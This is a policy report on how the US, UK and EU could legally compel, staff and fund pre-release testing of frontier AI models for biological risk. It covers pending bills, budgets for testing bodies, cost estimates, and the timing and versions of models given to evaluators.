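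CAISI has much less say over what developers do after testing. NIST describes the expected response to CAISI's findings as "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot delay a launch. A developer can legally decline to sign an agreement, and officials could then test only the released version, with its safeguards in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. No statute established CAISI, so an administration can redirect it at will. Its officials were reporting informally to a White House office by November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

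Britain has no statute on frontier AI either, so UK AISI is in much the same position. It tests models for biological misuse with the developers' consent, and it cannot compel access or hold back a release. It also depends on the goodwill of the US government. When that government blocked its early access to American models, UK AISI had no power under British law to insist on it.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a separate voluntary review. The order deals only with hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model with alarming biological capabilities but ordinary hacking ability would fall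 outside the order.

Under the order, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A developer could offer only three days and still be within the framework. The period runs up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public launch may come later. The order expressly bars using this section to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so a developer that does not take part faces no penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if reviewers run out of time.

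Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the terms on which companies take part. Without seeing those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the government asks for anything beyond what CAISI's agreements already provide.

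Later in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and relying largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though it did not rule out regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. A company that misses the deadline risks angering the President, which may matter a great deal, but the accord does not let him impose a fine. An audit would cover biology only if the auditor's brief included it. The auditors also work for the companies that hire them, so the accord does not by itself give government evaluators access to a model.

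Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but thinks pledges are not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its commitments.

### The 90-minute demand

In December Hashim and colleagues wrote that a Senate bill requiring a licence for each advanced model would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They gave no example, and the remark is puzzling because an executive order disclaims licensing. They were most likely referring to the government's treatment of Claude Fable, the public version of Mythos.

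SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that officials feared users would bypass Fable's safeguards and use the underlying hacking capabilities, and raised this with Anthropic through back channels. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. Commerce later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. The Congressional Research Service also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and invites Congress to compare this with the voluntary approach of the June order.

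When the government can restrict a company's product at such short notice, the company has a strong reason to clear the next one with officials before release. If developers now do this routinely, the administration has a licensing system in practice without a licensing law. This is an inference from one well-documented case, which cannot show that officials approve every release.

The legal basis is also uncertain. A demand to exclude foreign nationals resembles American export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. These controls already cover many dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them, so they might also extend to a model with hazardous biological capabilities. However, they would let the government restrict who may use the model without giving any evaluator the right to test it first.

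SecureBio takes the episode as a warning about what would happen if a model crossed a dangerous biological threshold. Officials had a fairly clear idea of what a dangerous hacking capability looked like. Biological uplift is a matter of degree, and causing harm with a model's advice still requires physical laboratory work, so officials would have a harder judgment to make, possibly in an afternoon.

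### Purchasing power and the Defense Production Act

SecureBio would start by having federal policy require an independent evaluation of biological capabilities for any model that an agency buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks found would also get a safe harbour, which would protect them from some legal liability if someone later used the model to cause harm. SecureBio argues that developers would value this protection because they already face this kind of legal risk.

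This resembles the NIH guidelines, which bind laboratories that take federal money, and it has a similar weakness, since a developer could forgo government sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Those agencies would therefore find it hard to go without a leading model. Agencies could still use the condition to obtain results from companies that want federal contracts, currently including most of the leading ones, but they could not use it to keep a model from other customers.

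The safe harbour might leave victims with nobody to sue if a developer passed the required tests and its model then helped someone carry out an attack. InfoCom reports that Amodei, by contrast, wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have met every safety requirement. A narrower protection, covering only what developers disclose to evaluators, would encourage candour without shielding them from liability for a reckless release.

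Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed another route, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let presidents direct industry for national defence. The act allows the government to demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might persuade its executives to comply.

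President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act. It required companies training very large models to report on their security and the results of their safety tests, including those on biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure. A president could revive such reporting without waiting for Congress. But a right to demand reports is weaker than a right to examine the model, and a law for directing production probably does not give the government a general power to forbid a release. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and a later president could drop the reporting rule as quickly as President Trump did.

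### Statutes in force

American states have gone further than Congress. *United States*, Tam's survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes four state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the catastrophic risks they must address include expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. None of the duties Tam lists requires a developer to give a state evaluator its model before release, and even with that access, a state would struggle to staff a biological testing laboratory. The laws do, however, give public authorities written commitments that they can hold companies to.

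The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's accompanying code of practice requires signatories to assess every such model for risks including biological weapons.

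If the Commission cannot tell from documents whether a developer has complied, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it demand access through the model's interface or by further technical means, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such an order risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion.

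These powers fall short of what the scientists' proposal requires. No developer needs the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Act mainly covers models on the European market. A developer in California can therefore use a model internally for months before the Commission has a clear right to see it. A recall also does little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

### The bills before Congress

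Three bills would give the United States government comparable or stronger legal authority. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and what happens if the regulator doesn't act.

The FRONTIER Act would place the fewest demands on developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026, building on a 269-page draft they had published in June. That draft would have given CAISI a legal foundation and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The July bill called for independent audits and assessments of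 catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan revised it in November so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, as Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

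Under the revised bill, independent verification organisations, which are outside expert bodies, would test models on the regulator's behalf. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so officials might be able to block a model without having told its developer in advance what it had to achieve.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the first week of December, also relies on verification organisations, but it would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. With only a power to block, officials would have to find a reason to stop a release in time, whereas a licence would prevent release until the developer had satisfied them. This difference matters a good deal in biology, where tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4, and a licence would require every company to do the same.

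The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with current sponsors from both parties (Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain in capability. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

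Hashim calls SAFE the strongest of the three but says its timetable is the biggest problem. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other duties would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary would still depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements to learn which models to halt.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these bills contains a ladder of biological risk like the one the scientists asked for. FRONTIER bases its tiers on the size of the developer, so a small company with a hazardous model would have lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one. Laboratory rules, by contrast, don't relax the requirements for growing a dangerous organism because the laboratory is small. SAFE comes closest because its regulator could use its general power to set standards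 to write graded biological ones. MONITOR's regulator could perhaps do something similar through licence conditions.

The legal definition of danger can determine when the government may intervene. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that an incident during structured testing would not count, so an alarming result in a biological test would not activate the power. The bill also covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that, if offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude a model in its first week on sale.

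Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would allow the government to stop a model over any of three dangers, including biological weapons. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must be foreseeable and near-term, and it must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

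That test suits biological evidence badly, because an uplift study provides little evidence about whether anybody is about to attempt an attack. A judge could accept all its findings and still decide that no attack was near. Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Fable episode supports him, since Commerce did not have to go to a judge then. It also shows why a developer would want a judge involved. A hearing would force officials to state their reasons and would protect companies from political retaliation, and a court can act quickly if the law sets a deadline.

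Amodei went further on 30 November. InfoCom reports that he now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, a power to block both training and deployment under certain conditions, and freedom for states to adopt stricter rules. His company's earlier draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Representative Pramila Jayapal goes furthest, proposing that every AI company hold a public charter and every high-risk system get federal approval before release. Her plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

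It is uncertain whether Congress has the votes for any of this. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, by Lau and colleagues' count. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win that many Republicans without weakening the rules until they are of little use. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as incident reporting, through which the government would learn of accidents but would not get access to models for biological testing.

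### The case against compulsion

Opponents of mandatory review worry about delay. Developers release new versions every few months, and reviewing each one would hold back useful products, including tools for biologists working on vaccines, along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that some delay is tolerable. InfoCom reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and plans to try a 14-day pause before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. A 30-day review would cause a delay of similar length. However, a company can end its own pause at any time, while an understaffed agency may take months to respond. A statute could limit delays by giving the agency a deadline and requiring full reviews only for models that screening tests flag.

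President Trump's main argument against strict rules is that they could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei replies that tighter export controls on chips would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful. That depends on how well the controls work. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. A law that bound all American developers would at least remove the pressure they put on one another, since no company would lose customers to a domestic rival that had skipped the tests.

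Congress could also set standards too early. Specialists have not agreed which biological capabilities matter most, and SecureBio itself expects no single clear line between safe and dangerous models. A threshold written into statute in 2027 might measure the wrong thing by 2029, and developers would train their models to pass it. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of legislation but a much weaker reason to leave access voluntary, because evaluators can examine a model before anyone agrees what score should block it, and their results would help settle that question. Congress could require access now, have the regulator write and revise the tiers, and limit the power to block models to severe cases until the tests improve.

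The last objection is that compulsion could damage a working relationship. Developers now volunteer reduced-safeguard versions and answer questions that no statute requires them to answer, and a company facing penalties might let its lawyers decide what evaluators see. This risk is real, but cooperation already varies by company. SecureBio observes that developers give outside evaluators differing amounts of access, often define the scope of the tests themselves, and have no obligation to act on the results. The voluntary system also did not protect Anthropic from compulsion over Fable, when it had to comply within 90 minutes, with no published standard and no established procedure for contesting the decision.

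### The sources of authority compared

| Source of authority | Covers biology? | Compels access? | Can stop a release? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Yes | No | No | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, hacking only | No | No | No legal penalty |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditor's brief | No | No | Political pressure |
| State laws | Yes, in California | No; reports and, in Illinois, audits | No | Penalties for breaking reporting duties |
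| Procurement with a safe harbour (proposal) | Yes | Only for models the government buys | No | Loss of federal sales and liability protection |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the president so orders | Reports; access to models is untested | Doubtful | Fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| Commerce Department's restriction on Fable | Used over hacking; might extend to biology | No | Yes, in effect | Unclear, as is the legal basis |
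| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in an investigation | Yes, on the European market | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only after an incident | No; incident reports | Shutdown after an incident | Up to $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, by name | Yes, for registered outside evaluators | Only through a federal judge | Commerce may go to court if the danger is near-term |
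| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, as a catastrophic risk | Yes, for verification organisations | Yes | Government may block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Probably, through safety standards | Yes, for government evaluators | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties or a halt order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Probably, through licensing | Yes, for verification organisations | Yes, unless the regulator approves | No licence, so no lawful release |

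## Building the evaluating body

An agency with a right to examine AI models also needs facilities and staff who can recognise when a model's help with biology is dangerous. It has to recruit those staff from a small pool and compete with AI companies that can pay many times more. Britain spends about eight times as much on its testing body as the United States does, although the main companies both test are American.

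### What to hire, borrow or contract out

Biological evaluation requires biologists with laboratory experience, machine-learning engineers, and threat analysts with security clearances. It also requires computing power, secure rooms, a wet laboratory (one equipped for live experiments), and approval for trials with human participants. An agency can hire its own staff and build its own facilities, borrow them from national laboratories and other parts of government, or pay a contractor.

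At least a few biologists should be permanent employees. Language models write fluent biology, and someone has to distinguish procedures that would work from those that only look right. The UK AI Security Institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, makes this a central part of the post and specifies a PhD or equivalent experience. The virologist would also help design tests and explain the results to senior officials, work that continues from one model to the next. But a small staff cannot cover viruses, bacteria, toxins and crop diseases in depth, so the agency should borrow specialists from national laboratories for particular questions. It can also hire outside groups to write tests. One possible supplier is SecureBio, whose researchers devised the tiers for users' requests. Its *2025 in Review* mentions briefing CAISI staff who work on biological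 standards. An outside group can start quickly, but it may also have the developer as a client.

Engineers are harder to borrow, because test software needs constant changes as developers alter how their models run. An agency should therefore hire them, but pay is the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

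UK AISI partly gets round civil service pay scales with a technical allowance. At its top grade, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. Even with the allowance, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Short tours bring in people who know current methods, but staff then have to be replaced often.

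An evaluating body should borrow threat analysts from intelligence and defence agencies, because analysts who left those agencies for good would lose access to current intelligence, and training new ones would be slow. UK AISI's virologist must pass Developed Vetting, a security check that typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. This rules out many foreign scientists, but the body could still employ them on tests that involve no secret material.

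An agency can rent ordinary computing from commercial suppliers, but it will probably have to borrow classified computing. *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, another advertisement from the UK AI Security Institute, lists working out what the team needs from classified systems as a task shared with government partners such as the Ministry of Defence. Borrowing secure rooms also makes sense at first, but an agency should have its own once classified tests become routine, because if it has only 30 days with a model, it cannot wait six weeks for another department's room.

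No government should build a laboratory just to test AI. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report, puts planned investment at £1 billion for the biosecurity centre at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratories at Porton Down. Most uplift studies don't need facilities on that scale. Researchers can test whether beginners can carry out difficult techniques using harmless organisms in a university or commercial laboratory. UK AISI already runs laboratory studies with novices, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Government laboratories should handle any work involving dangerous organisms or secret information.

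Trials on people also need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. An agency would do best to use an existing committee that regularly reviews laboratory research, such as one from NIH. These committees already consider whether a study could harm its participants. Here they would also have to consider whether participants could learn something harmful, and how to screen volunteers. If the committee approved a standard design in advance, it would save time by reviewing only what had changed for each new model.

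### CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation, but its main work of testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

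Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's total funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. That money has to pay for all of CAISI's work, including cyber evaluations and tests of foreign models.

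CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job in April. The White House had him removed after four days, partly over his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Department of Energy official, succeeded him and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Burns's removal could make recruitment harder than the budget alone suggests, since experts from AI companies now have reason to fear giving up their equity and then losing the government job.

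In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI continues to test models despite all this. Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But CAISI has few such people. Transformer says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, as The New York Times reports, CAISI has fewer than 35 to cover all its subjects. CAISI's actual number could be somewhat higher, because UK AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff, not including those in policy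 and operations.

CAISI makes up for its small size by drawing on other agencies. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which began in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and NIH. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Members lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This gives CAISI access to biologists and laboratories that it could not afford itself. But the announcement mentions no separate budget for the taskforce, and a national laboratory with urgent work of its own may have nobody to spare in the week a developer delivers a model, so CAISI needs enough biologists of its own to carry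 out an examination when its partners are busy.

Members of both parties support more money for CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require. Transformer reports that the House Appropriations Committee's limits had capped the bill at $20 million.

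The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered placing it in another department. Moving it to the Department of Energy would bring it closer to the national laboratories and their computing. But a move would disrupt CAISI, which already lacks a permanent director, and agreements to share staff could bring many of the same benefits sooner.

### UK AISI

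Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced UK AISI in November 2023, and by May 2026 it had £360 million of government backing. Published comparisons with CAISI differ, mainly because they count CAISI's money differently. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's total and gives a ratio of almost six to one, which implies a UK budget of a little under $90 million.

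In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That was about $160 million at that month's exchange rate, equal to 16 years of CAISI's regular funding.

UK AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and weapons policy specialists. Behavioural scientists matter because uplift depends on what people do with a model's answers, which testing the model alone cannot measure. The team studies both specialised biological models and general-purpose ones. UK AISI has hired for the skills that every examination needs, and it relies on the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Porton Down, for some of the others.

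UK AISI planned to expand the team's work greatly in the year from summer 2026. The advertisement for a programme manager still describes the team as small, and the institute was recruiting a senior virologist as late as September. People who understand both pathogens and AI therefore remain scarce despite the funding, and the vetting rules further reduce the number who are eligible.

Despite its resources, the institute also has limited information. Developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models, so the researchers have to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour. UK AISI publishes some of its work but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies. The government has promised a second edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which will include an assessment of biological capabilities.

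### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab in the same October package, but UK AISI remains responsible for testing frontier models before release. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The government describes it, in a text that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, as an independent non-profit that will develop practical tools for biological defence.

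The lab will receive £100 million of public money. The government has also announced up to £200 million in non-cash support from companies. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits can pay for running a company's models, but not for a virologist's salary or a laboratory lease. They also give the companies an interest in the lab's success, which would matter more if the lab began to judge their models.

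WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports a further £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures, for a total of £165 million. Better detection and faster vaccines would reduce the harm from an attack even if the attacker had used a model that no government had tested. The lab could also help UK AISI by training people in both AI and biology, though the two are likely to compete for the same recruits at first.

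### Sizing a team

The cost of a biological testing team depends mostly on how many models it examines in full. The estimate below covers a year of major releases from the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. The workloads and unit costs are illustrative assumptions:

- Each developer makes four major releases a year, or 20 in all. Screening tests send ten of them to a full examination and ten to a short review.
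- A full examination takes eight people five weeks, or 40 staff weeks. A short review takes four people one week, or 4 staff weeks.
- Each tester works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them examining models. The rest goes on writing new tests, checking old ones and briefing officials.
- Five more people handle management, security, contracts and ethics approvals.
- Each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. UK AISI's top salary, with the employer's pension contribution, comes to about $223,000.
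- Computing costs $200,000 for a full examination and $20,000 for a short review.
- Each full examination includes a computer-based study with paid participants, at $150,000.
- The team runs two laboratory trials a year, at $2 million each.
- Secure rooms and classified computing cost $2 million a year.

The number of testers follows from the first three assumptions:

staff weeks = (10 × 40) + (10 × 4) = 440

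testers = 440 ÷ 22 = 20

The team has 25 people, including the five support staff. The table compares this middle case with a lean version, which examines only five models in full and runs no laboratory trials, and with a version that examines every release in full.

| | Lean | Middle | Every release in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full examinations | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Short reviews | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Staff, including support | 17 | 25 | 42 |
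| Staff costs | $5.1m | $7.5m | $12.6m |
| Computing for tests | $1.3m | $2.2m | $4.0m |
| Computer-based studies | $0.75m | $1.5m | $3.0m |
| Laboratory trials | None | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Secure rooms and classified computing | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| **Total** | **$9.15m** | **$17.2m** | **$25.6m** |

The middle version would cost 1.7 times CAISI's entire regular budget, and more than the $15 million CAISI has with the loan. Even the lean version would leave less than $1 million for cyber testing and everything else. Doubling CAISI's budget to $20 million would cover the middle version and leave only $2.8 million. The middle version would take about a sixth of the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind, or a little over a fifth of UK AISI's current annual budget.

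If TRAINS members paid for the laboratory trials and secure facilities, CAISI's cost for the middle version would be reduced to $11.2 million, though taxpayers would still pay the rest through other agencies.

Computing is the least certain of these costs. UK AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate what models can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. The warning concerned hacking, but it should also apply to biological tasks on which a model does better by working longer. If each full examination used $1 million of computing, the middle version would cost $25.2 million.

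The estimate may also be based on too few releases, since Anthropic alone put out at least five new models or versions between June and mid-November 2026. It leaves out biological design tools as well. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI lead tests of those tools too, with help from TRAINS and funding to match its responsibilities.

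An annual total also doesn't show busy periods. Twenty testers can carry out two full examinations at once, with four people left over. If three developers deliver models in the same month, one developer has to wait or accept a less thorough test. A government could keep a reserve of trained biologists in the national laboratories for busy months, which would cost less than employing them as testers all year.

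### Signs of too little capacity

An agency with too few people tends to publish its results late. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. The delay did little harm because Anthropic was keeping the model from the public, but after an ordinary release, customers would already have been using it for most of a week. Speed alone is not enough. CAISI appears to have tested the Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department forced them offline, yet Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, a problem that more staff would not have solved.

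Reused tests are another sign. With 20 releases a year, a new model arrives about every two and a half weeks, and a team with only two or three biologists will struggle to write new questions that quickly. It will reuse old ones even when they no longer distinguish between models, as happened with Anthropic's illustrated virology questions. Some repetition is useful because officials need the same tests to compare models. But if every test in a new report also appeared in the last one, the evaluators probably had no time to look for new dangers.

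An overstretched agency also relies more on the developer's own evidence. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI found less, but it may have reported problems privately or in classified form. Since CAISI stopped publishing in June, outsiders have had no good way to tell whether it lacked the staff to find vulnerabilities or the permission to disclose them.

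An agency could show its capacity without revealing hazardous information. For each model, it could publish when it received access, when it delivered its findings, what share of its tests were new, and which conclusions rested on its own measurements. Congress could then see whether a larger budget had led to earlier and more independent results.

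## Getting the model: when, which version and how deep

How much evaluators can find depends on when they get the model, which version they get, and whether they may do more than ask it questions. Even a well-staffed agency will learn little if it gets the model three days before launch with every filter switched on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually have days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

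### When the evaluators get the model

Evaluators can start testing during training, using a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through). At that stage, the developer can still remove hazardous material from the remaining training data, change its plans for later training, or improve security before there is a finished model to steal. But a checkpoint is a weak basis for assigning a tier. It may lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, so a low score is weak evidence that the finished model will also score low. A high score deserves more weight, because further training usually makes a model more capable. Evaluators can also use a checkpoint to check that their software works with the new model while they still have time to fix any problems.

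The next opportunity comes before the developer's own staff start using the finished model. Much of the model's knowledge is fixed by then, and removing a dangerous skill may require expensive retraining. The developer can still decide which employees get an unfiltered version, which tools the model may use, and how to guard its weights, the parameter files that make up the model. Few people have access at this stage and the company knows who they are, so theft is probably the main biological risk.

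The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking, ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. Until then, the developer can change the list of partners and the conditions they must accept, and the order gives officials a part in choosing the partners. Public release typically comes later, so the total wait can exceed 30 days, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Fenwick. A biological evaluator could use the extra time to continue slower tests while a few vetted organisations try the model.

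Just before public release, the developer can still adjust filters, tighten account checks, limit advanced biology to vetted users, or postpone the launch. Evaluators also see something very close to what the public will use. However, postponement is most expensive at this point, since the company may have announced a date and reserved computing capacity for new customers. An authority would do best to rehearse on a checkpoint and then hold its main examination before the partner release.

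A government can also test released products without the developer's consent, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did in 2026. Such tests cannot show what an unreleased model can do, or how capable a released one is with its safeguards off. Testers may also be unable to interpret the responses they get. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that two companies removed parts of the investigators' chats, and that the auditors could not tell whether they were seeing a safeguard or an error. The GAO's tests did not measure uplift, because they did not concern biology and included no comparison with internet searches. A later covert study could add that comparison, but only after the model's release.

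### Which version they test

Evaluators need both the final product, which shows what an ordinary user can get with filters and refusal training in place, and a reduced-safeguard version, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past those protections. They have to compare the two to tell how much of a model's apparent safety comes from its safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), takes this approach by defining a "model" for risk assessment to include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

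An evaluator without access to a model's restricted version may badly misjudge the model. Tests of Claude Fable 5 alone, for example, would largely have measured the biology filters that distinguish it from Mythos 5. Foreign governments face this problem in practice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners in September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

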